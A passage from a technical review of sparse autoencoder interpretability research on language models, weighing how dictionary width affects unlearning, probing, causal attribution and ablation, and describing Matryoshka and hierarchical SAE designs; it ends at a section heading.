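A study of unlearning found more favorable results for wide dictionaries, at least in larger models. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) tried to make models forget particular people. They first fine-tuned four small models on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors, whom the models could not have learned about anywhere else.

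The team trained SAEs at every layer, with widths from 4,000 to 64,000. For each author to be forgotten, they ranked latents by how much more strongly they fired on questions about that author than on questions about the others. They then scaled down the top 50 to 500 latents while the model was running, reducing the top-ranked latent to less than 2% of its value and lower-ranked ones by less.

They measured selectivity, which is the increase in the model's prediction loss on the target author divided by the increase on the authors it should remember. A value of 1 means the intervention increased both losses equally. The table shows averages over all layers.

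| Width | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 8K | 2.27 | 2.60 | 1.10 | 3.57 |
| 16K | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 32K | 2.06 | 2.92 | 5.18 | 4.63 |
| 64K | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Wider dictionaries were much more selective in the two largest models and slightly less selective in the smallest. Hatua and colleagues suggest that a wider SAE helps only when the model itself keeps the relevant information separate. As evidence, they measured what share of the latents active on either the target author or the others were active on both. In Llama, this share fell from 94% to 33% as the dictionary widened, but in GPT-2 Small it stayed at about 96%.

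A higher ratio does not necessarily mean a better intervention. As the dictionary widened in Llama, the increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, grew from 8.2 to 132.7 on the target authors and from 3.0 to 23.8 on the authors the model should have remembered. The widest dictionary caused much more forgetting, but also about eight times as much unwanted damage. In GPT-2 Medium, the intervention became weaker as the dictionary widened, with the increase on target authors falling from 17.5 to 3.4. A fairer comparison would adjust each intervention until the unwanted damage was equal, then measure which width caused the most forgetting.

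The sparsity penalty on each latent also weakened as the dictionaries widened. Hatua and colleagues used the same penalty coefficient at every width for Llama, but reduced it in proportion to width for the GPT-2 models. The coefficient multiplies the average value of the latents, so the penalty on each one falls as the dictionary grows, even when the coefficient is fixed. Between the narrowest and widest dictionaries, it fell 16-fold for Llama and 256-fold for GPT-2. The paper does not report L0, so letting more latents fire could account for some of the improvement. The jump in GPT-2 Large from 1.10 to 4.32 with a single doubling of width also suggests that something besides the number of latents changed.

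Despite these problems, the study is a counterexample to the idea that wider dictionaries always make interventions less precise. Its results may differ from SAEBench's partly because turning down as many as 500 latents can cover most fragments of a split concept, while removing 20 may leave many in place. The task also differs, since an invented author is a narrow subject that a specific latent might suit, whereas gender is broad.

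### Comparisons with simpler methods

An SAE that improves with width can still be a poor choice if a method that needs less compute works better. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained some classifiers on SAE latents and others directly on the activations of Gemma 2 9B. Some tests had little training data, few positive examples or wrong labels, which are conditions in which SAEs might have helped.

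SAE classifiers beat ordinary classifiers on some datasets but did worse on average in every condition. Adding them to a set of ordinary classifiers didn't consistently help either. SAEs at first seemed good at exposing poor-quality datasets and misleading correlations, but simple methods gave similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how well SAEs do on practical tasks.

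Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. They trained detectors for harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on kinds of prompt that differed from the training data. Detectors that used SAEs did worse than linear probes trained directly on the activations, even though broad, meaningful latents might be expected to generalise well in this setting. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

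*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests both concept detection and steering, which means making a model talk about a chosen concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) summarise its method and results in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. For steering, researchers found the latent that best predicted a concept and increased its value while the model answered a question. Another model judged whether the answer was fluent, relevant and about the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better, as did fine-tuning. On detecting 500 concepts, four simpler methods beat the SAE. Later work has found that steering with SAEs improves when researchers choose the latents differently, so the selection method may explain part of the gap.

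The main results of all three projects compare SAEs with other methods rather than wide SAEs with narrow ones, so they don't show whether a wider dictionary would shrink the gaps. But there is reason to doubt that width could reverse the results on detection, because an SAE computes its latents from the activation, and they can't contain information about a concept that the activation lacks. With enough examples, a classifier trained on the full activation can learn anything the latents would reveal. Latents could still help when examples are scarce by making the information easier to use, but the tests with little training data found no such advantage.

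A linear probe is the better starting point for detecting a concept that the user can already name and has examples of. It also needs no dictionary, which removes most of the work of getting an answer.

### SAEs with random parts

Good scores would mean little if an SAE could get them without learning useful directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which found that partly random SAEs nearly matched trained ones on automated interpretability, also tests them on probing and editing. Some of these SAEs keep a random encoder or decoder. In others, decoder directions can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. The experiments varied L0 but used only one width per language model (73,728 latents for Gemma 2 2B and 131,072 for Llama 3 8B).

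On the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160, the best restricted BatchTopK SAE scored 0.69 on single-latent probing, compared with 0.72 for a fully trained one. The other test, RAVEL, involves editing one fact about a place or person while leaving others alone, such as making the model place Paris in Japan but still associate it with French. On RAVEL, the best restricted SAE scored 0.73 and the trained one scored 0.72.

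The researchers warn that "dictionary scale alone" can inflate probing scores, because some of tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. This could account for some of the apparent gain from wider dictionaries, but the researchers did not measure how the effect changes with width. Training the random versions at several widths would show how much of the gain comes from chance.

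The restricted SAEs were also less random than they sound. A latent whose direction keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature, so training can move these latents a long way towards real features. The SAE with the high probing score had a random decoder but a trained encoder, and the encoder determines when a latent fires.

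The version with a random encoder is a better test of chance matches. It scored only 0.64 on probing, about the same as the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got from a single coordinate of the residual stream at the same layer. Tens of thousands of random encoder directions therefore gave little or no advantage over the stream's 2,304 coordinates on these tasks, while training raised the score to 0.72.

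Fully trained SAEs also did significantly better than restricted ones in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so it may have missed a real difference. Training clearly helps, but the gaps are small enough that a good benchmark score is weak evidence for a correct dictionary. Some benchmarks are also more informative than others. When Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a Pythia model with random weights, scores for probing and spurious correlation removal were much lower than for the trained model, while automated interpretability scores were only slightly lower.

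### Finding concepts that nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues accept most of the negative results but argue that SAEs are better suited to discovery than to detection, steering or unlearning. In those three tasks a person acts on a concept they already know, whereas in discovery they have a question and are looking for the concept that answers it. A linear probe can detect surprise in news headlines, but only after someone has thought to look for surprise. The group includes the three researchers who later proposed the atomic-feature theory, so the same people have argued both for scaling SAEs and for using them for discovery.

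Their main evidence is a study by Movva and colleagues on generating hypotheses from text. The method trains an SAE on text embeddings, selects latents that predict an outcome (such as how many people click on a headline), and has a language model describe them. The hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from topic models, direct prompting or the raw embeddings, and people rated them more helpful.

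The other main example comes from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who used a close relative of SAEs to study how a model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, units for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. Experiments that changed the model's activations supported this explanation.

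Missed cases do less harm when a latent is used to discover hypotheses than when it is used to detect a concept. Once a researcher has used a latent to form the hypothesis that headlines about protests attract readers, they can test it by labeling headlines for protest directly, without the latent. A latent that fires on only half of the relevant headlines could still lead to the right hypothesis, but it would miss the other half if used as a detector.

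This argument favours wide dictionaries, because researchers can use an SAE to find only the concepts it represents recognisably. Specific latents are also useful. If the "rabbit" unit had fired on all animals, it would have been much weaker evidence that the model had planned its rhyme. But extra latents also produce more false positives. If no latent were related to an outcome, testing each at the 5% significance level would still produce about 800 false positives among 16,384 latents and 50,000 among a million. Researchers then need stricter thresholds or fresh data, and real but weak effects become harder to find.

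The studies that Peng, Movva and colleagues cite show that SAEs can help with discovery, but they are not evidence that wider SAEs help more. Testing this would require running the same discovery task with SAEs of several widths and counting the hypotheses from each that hold up on new data. The argument is also less relevant to people who start with a named concept, such as a company that wants to block requests for help with weapons, than to an auditor searching for an unexpected motive.

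## How many latents affect the model's output

Another way to judge a wider dictionary is to count the latents that change what the model predicts. If widening adds many latents but few that affect the output, it may be better to put the effort elsewhere. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, report that widening a dictionary from 16,000 latents to a million multiplied the number that fired by 15.6, but the number above a causal threshold by only 4.35.

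### Removing a latent, exactly or approximately

To ablate latent $i$, a researcher runs the model up to the SAE's layer and encodes the activation $a$. The researcher then subtracts $z_i d_i$, the latent's value times its decoder direction, from $a$, runs the remaining layers and compares the new output with the original one. Subtracting from $a$ leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place. If the researcher instead replaced $a$ with a reconstruction that lacks the latent, the change in output would include the damage done by the reconstruction error.

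Ablation is exact but slow. Latents that don't fire can be skipped, but if 100 fire on each token, testing each one separately on a 512-token text takes 51,200 runs through the later layers.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. The researcher chooses a number $M$ that summarises the output, such as the log-probability of the correct next word. One backward pass gives the gradient $\nabla M$, which measures how $M$ responds to a small change in each coordinate of the activation. Ablating latent $i$ changes the activation by $\delta = -z_i d_i$, so the estimated effect on $M$ is $\nabla M \cdot \delta$. The same gradient works for every latent, so estimating the effects for a whole dictionary takes little more computation than one forward and one backward pass.

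The estimate assumes that $M$ changes at a constant rate as the latent's value falls to zero. If $M = 1 - e^{-z}$ and the latent's value $z$ is 3, the gradient is only 0.05, so the estimated drop is 0.15, but removing the latent lowers $M$ by 0.95. *AtP* (2024) found many false negatives of this kind in attention, where a small change to an already dominant score has almost no effect but a large change does. Estimates can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that estimates for connections between model components were typically about twice the true effect and explained only 27% of its variation.

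Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the true effect as

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{smaller terms},$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, not from curvature at the component itself. Dividing the size of the second term by that of the first gives a warning score, and a value near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. Adding the second term corrects most of the problem for about three times the cost of a backward pass. They tested this on ordinary model components and left the extra curvature of SAE encoders to later work.

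### Latents that fire and latents that pass the threshold

Sarkar and Deka used seven Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The widths doubled from 16,384 to 1,048,576, and the SAEs had similar L0. For 200 passages of general text, each cut to at most 512 tokens, the researchers estimated how much every latent affected the model's predictions. Each latent's score was the average size of

$$\left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}\, z_i \right|,$$

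where $\mathcal{L}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the altered predictions are from the original ones.

They set the threshold so that 2% of the latents in the narrowest SAE, or 328, would pass. They then applied the same threshold, about $3.6 \times 10^{-6}$, to the wider SAEs. Because they chose the threshold to produce the count of 328, only the counts for the wider SAEs are findings. The last column gives values from a curve they fitted to the four widest SAEs.

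| Width | Latents above the threshold | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 | 37 |
| 32,768 | 240 | 73 |
| 65,536 | 171 | 143 |
| 131,072 | 532 | 275 |
| 262,144 | 488 | 512 |
| 524,288 | 763 | 893 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 | 1,385 |

Over the same range, the number of latents that fired on more than one token in 10,000 rose from 15,973 to 249,566, while the share of these latents that were causal fell from about 2.1% to 0.6%. Sarkar and Deka conclude that a layer has a limited causal capacity, which wider SAEs gradually fill, and that the remaining latents represent information that hardly affects the output.

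But the number of latents that affect the output was still growing. The last doubling of the width raised it by 87%, close to the 100% that proportional growth would give and well above the 55% that the fitted curve predicts for that step. This increase is more relevant to deciding whether to go beyond a million latents than the average over the whole range, which includes an early fall from 328 to 171.

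Sarkar and Deka also tried several types of SAE over a 16-fold range of widths, and the causal count grew only 1.3- to 1.6-fold. This supports slow growth, although those SAEs were much narrower than the widest one in the main comparison. Their results for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-410M are weaker evidence about width, because they used only one SAE for each model and set a new threshold at the top 2%, which guarantees that about 98% of latents fall below it.

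### What the fitted ceiling measures

The proposed limit is a quantity that Sarkar and Deka call causal dimensionality. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how each of the model's output scores responds to a small change in each coordinate of the activation. Averaging over texts gives

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\,[J^\top J], \qquad \kappa = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \bar\lambda_i \ln \bar\lambda_i\Big),$$

where the $\bar\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, scaled to add up to 1. The result, $\kappa$, is an effective number of independent directions to which the output responds. If it responded equally to ten perpendicular directions and to nothing else, $\kappa$ would be 10.

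Calculating $\Sigma$ exactly would take thousands of backward passes per text, so the researchers estimated $\kappa$ from the latent counts. They fitted

$$N(m) = \kappa\,(1 - e^{-m/\tau}),$$

where $m$ is the width and $\tau$ sets how quickly the count approaches its ceiling. The best fit had a ceiling of about 1,990 and a $\tau$ of 881,000, so reaching 95% of the ceiling would take about 2.6 million latents.

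The ceiling is poorly determined because the fit has two unknowns and only four data points. One method gave a 95% interval of 0 to 4,225 and another gave 545 to 5,130. Sarkar and Deka treat the estimate of 1,990 as an order of magnitude, but they call its ratio to the activation's 2,304 dimensions (0.86) robust because another curve gave 0.77. The ratio is no more certain than the estimate, since it only divides the estimate by a known constant.

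A more basic problem is that a limit on $\kappa$ doesn't limit the number of useful latents. $\kappa$ can't exceed 2,304 however many features the model stores in superposition, because a space has no more independent directions than dimensions. In the toy network that arranged five features as a pentagon in two dimensions, $\kappa$ would be at most 2 even if all five affected the output.

On the standard Gemma Scope SAEs, whose L0 varied with width, Sarkar and Deka found up to 28,801 latents above the threshold, more than 12 times the number of dimensions. They attribute the high count to the uneven L0 and explain that several latents can share a causal direction. The uneven L0 is a good reason to prefer the matched SAEs for comparing widths. But because latents can share a direction, their count need not converge to $\kappa$, contrary to what the fitted curve assumes.

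### How a latent can matter and still score low

A latent's score is an average over all 200 passages, including those where it doesn't fire. Because L0 is about the same at every width, a wider SAE spreads about the same number of firings over more latents. With 15.6 times as many latents firing, the average one fires about a sixteenth as often. Even if each firing affects the output just as much, the average score will be about a sixteenth as high.

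The choice of tokens makes this worse. Sarkar and Deka's settings specify scoring on the last token only, which appears to leave 200 positions. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000, the minimum to count as firing, has a 2% chance of firing at at least one of them, and scores zero if it doesn't. If 100 latents fire at each position, at most 20,000 different latents can score above zero, even in a dictionary of a million.

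The choice of text strongly affects which latents appear important. The researchers tested this with 56 latents in a Pythia-70M SAE that Marks and colleagues had earlier found to help the model make verbs agree with their subjects. On text written to test agreement, 43 of the 56 were among the top 2% of latents by attribution score. On general text, the method recovered only 4% of them. Latents that matter for a common grammatical task can therefore look unimportant in a general sample, and latents for rare topics are likely to look even less important.

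Splitting can lower the count even when the total effect stays the same. Suppose a general latent scores three times the threshold, and a wider SAE replaces it with five latents that each cover a fifth of its cases. Each new latent scores 0.6 times the threshold, so the count falls from one to zero. Sarkar and Deka suggest that splitting caused the dip at 65,536 latents, but they had not kept the decoder directions needed to check.

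If splitting and rarity push many latents just below the threshold, lowering it should make the causal count grow faster with width. This is what happened:

| Threshold, relative to the original | Growth in causal count from 16K to 1M |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.4 times |
| 0.3 | 12.3 times |
| 1 | 4.35 times |
| 3 | 3.1 times |
| 10 | 4.4 times |

At the lowest threshold, the causal count grew faster than the number of firing latents, so the gap disappeared. The result failed the team's preregistered robustness test, which required growth below 10 times at four or more of the five thresholds. The team argues that signal and noise can't be separated at the lower thresholds. That may be right, but the conclusion then depends on where noise begins. An appendix reports growth of 4.0 to 4.7 times for thresholds from a quarter to four times the original, which is hard to reconcile with 12.3 times at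 0.3.

Tests of the score also raise doubts about what it measures. For 1,000 latents in the narrowest SAE, its ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with exact activation patching but only 0.36 with ablation to zero. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one raised the causal count from 328 to 3,040, because nearly every latent then fired. A high count can therefore come from latents that detect nothing in particular. In a synthetic test with 50 known causal directions, none of the 24 SAEs recovered any of them.

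Given these problems, the study shows only that, on general text and with a fairly strict threshold, wider SAEs have a smaller share of latents with a large average effect. It does not show that the other latents have no effect.

### Removing latents one at a time

Testing latents where they fire avoids part of the averaging problem. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, did this for latents associated with a single word, such as "Manhattan", so they knew which output to check. They set each latent to zero wherever it fired in a sample of 4,096 short sequences and recorded the change in the model's score for that word, leaving out latents that fired fewer than five times. As controls, they removed other latents with similar activation values.

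Across seven combinations of model and SAE type, removing the single-word latents lowered their words' scores more than the controls did in 178 of 208 layers, but many of the effects were small. Removing a latent for an ordinary noun lowered its word's score by an average of 0.06, and only 13% of these latents changed the score by more than 0.1. For number latents, the average drop was 0.52, and 58% changed the score by more than 0.1.

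Whether a latent seems necessary also depends on the measure. Removing each of 2,872 single-word latents in Llama Scope SAEs lowered the word's score in 88% of cases and changed it by more than 0.1 in 70%. But when Cho and colleagues decoded the altered activation directly into words at the same layer, the word's rank stayed within twice its earlier value for 96% to 98% of latents in the two models with Llama Scope SAEs, compared with 62% to 71% for Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2. The team calls the Llama latents locally redundant because the remaining latents still represent the word.

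Width alone doesn't explain the difference between the Llama Scope and Gemma Scope rates. The Llama Scope SAEs were twice as wide, and a wider dictionary could plausibly have more latents with overlapping roles. But another set of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B was as wide as the Llama ones and had a rate of only 68%. The Llama SAEs also differed in language model, training data and training method.

The same study found more single-word latents in wider dictionaries. In GPT-2 small, their share rose from 0.8% of latents at an expansion factor of 4 to 1.48% at 32, so their number grew faster than the width. But Cho and colleagues did not compare the effects of removing these latents at different widths, so the added ones could be more or less important than those in the narrower dictionaries.

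### When a latent's effect depends on the context

A latent with a clear effect may not have the same effect in every context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed each latent from the SAE's reconstruction in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They grouped latents by whether these changes pointed in one direction, stayed within a few directions or were scattered.

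They used three types of SAE with 65,000 latents, all trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B that Sarkar and Deka studied. One group of latents came from a task about which country a city is in. Across the three SAEs, 10,632 of these latents had enough contexts to analyse. Only 25 had effects that kept to a single direction, about 19% had effects that varied mainly within a few directions, and most had no clear pattern.

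Latents whose effect on the output changes from prompt to prompt can still be important. The team also identified small groups of latents that fired on nearly every example of a task such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. One group of nine TopK latents was active when the model had to match trigger words to labels given in the prompt. Removing all nine lowered accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine other latents with similar firing rates and strengths left it at 94% on average. The correct output in such tasks depends on the prompt, so latents that help produce it need not favour any fixed set of words.

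Sarkar and Deka's score can detect such latents because it takes absolute values before averaging, so opposite effects don't cancel. Rare latents remain a problem even in tests built around a task. Of the 12,900 latents that Hoang and colleagues selected from the ReLU SAE for the city task, 5,185 had fewer than the required eight usable contexts. Since all their SAEs had the same width, the study can't show whether effects become more consistent as latents become more specific.

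### Reading a latent's role from the weights

A researcher can avoid sampling text by comparing a latent's directions with the model's weights. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns activations into word scores to find which words the latent promotes. They also multiplied it by the query and key matrices of the next layer's attention heads to see whether the latent affects which earlier tokens a token attends to, or how strongly later tokens attend to that token.

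They then checked the predictions by removing each latent on text where it fired strongly. Removing a latent that the weights linked to a set of similar words changed the score of its top word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for a control latent with a decoder direction of similar length. Removing latents that the weights linked to attention also changed attention far more than removing controls did. Some latents with no obvious verbal meaning therefore measurably affect attention, and a count of promoted words would miss this effect.

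Weight-based tests don't give latents lower scores for firing rarely, but they can still give lower scores to latents in wide dictionaries. About 54% of latents in the Gemma 2 9B SAEs passed a test for focusing attention on a few others, compared with 10% in the Llama SAEs, which were twice as wide. Liu and Deng suggest that splitting may be one reason. If a wider SAE replaces a latent with direction $x$ with two whose directions are $\alpha x$ and $(1-\alpha)x$, the first one's attention scores are only $\alpha$ times as large as the original's.

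This derivation omits a step of the paper's method, which rescales each decoder direction to a standard size before multiplying it by the attention weights. Rescaling removes the factor $\alpha$. Dilution is still possible if the new latents point in different directions. The argument applies more directly to ablation, because ablating a latent that contributes less to the activation usually has a smaller effect.

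The test also divides attention among all the latents in the dictionary, although only a few are active in real text. Suppose one latent gets $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as much attention as each of the others. If its direction and the model stay the same, its share is 57% in a dictionary of 16,384, 40% in one of 32,768 and 2% in one of a million. A fixed cutoff would therefore reject more latents as the dictionary widened. Liu and Deng offer this dilution as a hypothesis, because they compared different models and did not vary width within one.

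### What would show that extra latents are idle

Some latents probably have almost no effect on the model's output. In the experiment by Braun and colleagues, an ordinary SAE had hundreds of latents near a direction that barely affected the output. To show that most latents in a wide dictionary have little effect, researchers would have to remove them together, because many small effects can add up. About 248,000 of the firing latents in Sarkar and Deka's widest SAE scored below the threshold. If they all scored just below it, their scores would total almost 0.9. The 1,427 causal latents would total about 0.005 if they all scored just above it. Most latents below the threshold probably score much lower than that, but the threshold alone doesn't rule out a large combined effect.

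The effects of individual latents don't always predict the effect of a group. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed random subsets of the 16 most active latents on each prompt in three language models. A formula that gave each latent a fixed effect and added these up ranked new subsets by their effect almost correctly, with an average correlation of 0.978. Allowing for interactions between pairs raised the correlation to 0.996. This suggests that the effects of strong latents roughly add up, but Ma and colleagues did not test thousands of weak ones, and they estimated the individual effects from group removals, not from removing one latent at a time.

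Adding up separate ablations can also overstate a group's importance. In GPT-2 small, Delisle and Tan found that removing the 50 latents with the largest individual effects one at a time increased prediction loss by a total of 4.8, while removing a cluster of 455 latents together increased it by only 2.4. The two sets were chosen differently, so these totals aren't directly comparable, but they fit the finding that some latents look important only because removing one on its own upsets a balance with others.

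A convincing group test would remove all the latents below the threshold at once while leaving the reconstruction error in place. It would then compare how much the model's predictions worsened with the effect of removing random groups of latents that have similar firing rates and a similar total contribution to the activation. If the predictions hardly changed, the latents below the threshold would have little combined effect on that text. If the predictions became much worse, many latents would each have a small causal effect that counting latents above a threshold would have missed.

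Testing for splitting requires comparing dictionaries of different widths. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes a suitable method, developed for an SAE on an image model. The method removes a latent from one SAE and its closest match from another, and counts the two as equivalent if their effects differ by at most half the size of the first latent's effect. It also tries a weighted combination of several latents in place of the single match, in case the original latent has split. Applying this method to a narrow and a wide dictionary could show whether a group of specific latents has the same effect as one general latent or adds something new.

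Researchers would also need text on which the rare latents fire, because a latent for a little-known chemical can't affect the output in 200 ordinary passages that never mention it. They may not need attribution patching for a sample that small. With 100 active latents at each of 200 positions, ablating each active latent separately to measure its exact effect would take only 20,000 runs through the later layers, so most of the effort could go into finding the right text.

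## Training dictionaries for disentangled and causal features

If many latents in a wide dictionary hardly affect the model's output, researchers may gain more by changing what SAEs learn than by adding latents. Since 2024, several groups have argued for this and built dictionaries with different training goals.

### The argument for better latents

The argument has two parts, one for each term in the standard loss. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, object to the reconstruction term. They write that SAEs "focus on the wrong goal", because a feature's contribution to squared error may have little to do with its effect on the model's behaviour. In their example, an ordinary SAE devoted 593 latents to the high-variance direction, although that direction barely affected the output. This mismatch matters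 because an SAE can keep splitting latents to reduce its error, so it may use much of its capacity on patterns that the model hardly uses. If the model had a small, fixed set of features, the SAE would eventually learn them all despite the mismatch.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) contrasts SAEs with ordinary deep learning, where larger models have both lower training loss and better capabilities. Larger SAEs also have lower training loss, but they often do worse on tasks because they use the extra latents to describe each input with fewer active ones. This sparsity favours splitting, absorption and latents for fixed combinations such as "red triangle". Bussmann and colleagues blame "myopic training objectives", which they think simple changes can fix, and present their method as a way to train very large dictionaries.

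Both groups want latents that are disentangled, meaning each represents one property and can change without affecting the others. The term comes from older research, which, as Templeton and colleagues point out, usually assumes no more properties than dimensions. SAEs have to separate many more properties than dimensions, so changing one latent can slightly disturb what others represent.

*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) supports the complaint about reconstruction with evidence from outside language. It describes 15 dictionaries trained on an astronomy model, including one with 8,192 latents that left only 3.2% of the variance unexplained. When used to steer the model, 13 of the 15 did worse than a direction found by subtracting one average activation from another, and reconstruction error did not predict which dictionaries would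 steer well. Results also varied so much between random seeds that comparing training methods with one seed each could easily mislead.

### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, keeps its latents in a fixed order. It reconstructs each activation several times, first with only the earliest latents and then with progressively more. If $M$ is the set of nested sizes, the loss is

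$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert x - b - \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i d_i \Big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where $z_i$ and $d_i$ are the value and decoder direction of latent $i$, $b$ is a learned offset and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the auxiliary loss that revives dead latents. In their main experiment, Bussmann and colleagues used sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions.

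The earlier example of the word "short" shows how this discourages absorption. In that example, 5% of tokens were "short" and 20% were other words starting with S. Suppose the nested dictionaries have 1 and 2 latents, and the "starts with S" latent comes first.

| Squared error | Faithful dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| First latent only, on another S word | 0 | 0 |
| First latent only, on "short" | 1 | 2 |
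| First latent only, average over all tokens | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Both latents, average over all tokens | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary SAE's loss includes only the error with both latents. That error is the same for both dictionaries, so the one with absorption has the lower loss because its sparsity penalty is smaller. The nested loss also includes the error with one latent, which adds 0.05 to the absorbing dictionary's loss relative to the faithful one's. With an L1 coefficient of 0.2, absorption reduces the penalty by only about 0.006, so the faithful dictionary has the lower nested loss.

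The faithful dictionary is still not quite optimal. Tilting the first latent about 7 degrees towards "short" reduces the sum of the two errors from 0.050 to 0.044, because the latent then reconstructs more when used alone. This is a mild form of hedging, the blending of features that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found in narrow SAEs. The nested loss therefore replaces a large distortion with a smaller one.

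Bussmann and colleagues found the expected difference in a toy model with a tree of 20 features, where an ordinary SAE's general latents didn't fire whenever a more specific one did. They also found it in a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the female-words latent no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity had both a female-words latent that still fired on "Lily" and a separate latent for "Lily".

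On Gemma 2 2B, they compared Matryoshka and ordinary BatchTopK SAEs with the same width, training data and L0 of 40.

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed to detect a first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The Matryoshka latents also had less in common with one another. In a separate comparison at 36,864 latents, a meta-SAE, which breaks decoder directions into shared parts, explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka SAE's directions and 55% in the ordinary SAE's.

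Matryoshka SAEs have slightly worse reconstruction and take about 50% longer to train. When Bussmann and colleagues gave less weight to the smaller nested dictionaries, the reconstructions degraded the model's predictions less, but absorption increased. The benefit also depends on the model. On a small chess model, where researchers know which board features to look for, Matryoshka SAEs recovered no more of them than other designs.

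The nested loss protects some latents from absorption more than others. Over half of the 65,536 latents are in the last group and contribute only to the full reconstruction. If a general latent and a more specific one are both in that group, the nested loss encourages absorption as much as an ordinary SAE's loss does. First letters are common enough to get early latents, so the absorption test provides little evidence about rare general concepts. The Matryoshka loss has been used beyond small experiments, in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2.

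### Hierarchical SAEs

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build general and specific latents into the structure of the SAE. Each general latent, or parent, has a small SAE of its own, whose latents are its children. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \big( z_j d_j + U_j\, S_j(V_j x) \big).$$

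For each of the $k$ most active parents, the matrix $V_j$ maps the activation to a space of four or eight dimensions. The child SAE $S_j$ activates one latent in that space, and $U_j$ maps its output back. The combined output for "corgi" is then the direction for "dog" plus whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs. A child can fire only when its parent does, so it can't absorb the parent, but one parent can still absorb another. The loss also includes a small term for the error when reconstructing from the parents alone, which keeps them meaningful without their children.

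Children add little computation because the SAE skips those whose parents are inactive. With Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, 16,384 parents, 32 of them active, and 16 children per parent, running the child SAEs adds less than 2% to the computation needed to score the parents. The whole SAE has about 380 million weights, compared with 1.3 billion for an ordinary dictionary with the same number of latents.

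On Gemma 2 2B, hierarchical SAEs had less absorption than TopK SAEs, and their absorption rose more slowly with width. Their latents also depended less on the language of the text. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages into French and compared the eight most active latents at the end of each version. The two sets differed by an average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16 for the hierarchical SAE, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary SAE.

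With 64 children per parent, a hierarchical SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE that took four times as much compute. It saves compute but not latents, because the children greatly outnumber the parents. The comparison also favours the hierarchical SAE on sparsity, because it can have 32 active children in addition to its 32 active parents, while the ordinary SAE had 32 active latents in total. Muchane and colleagues present the design as a way to build much larger dictionaries.

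### Matching the model's output

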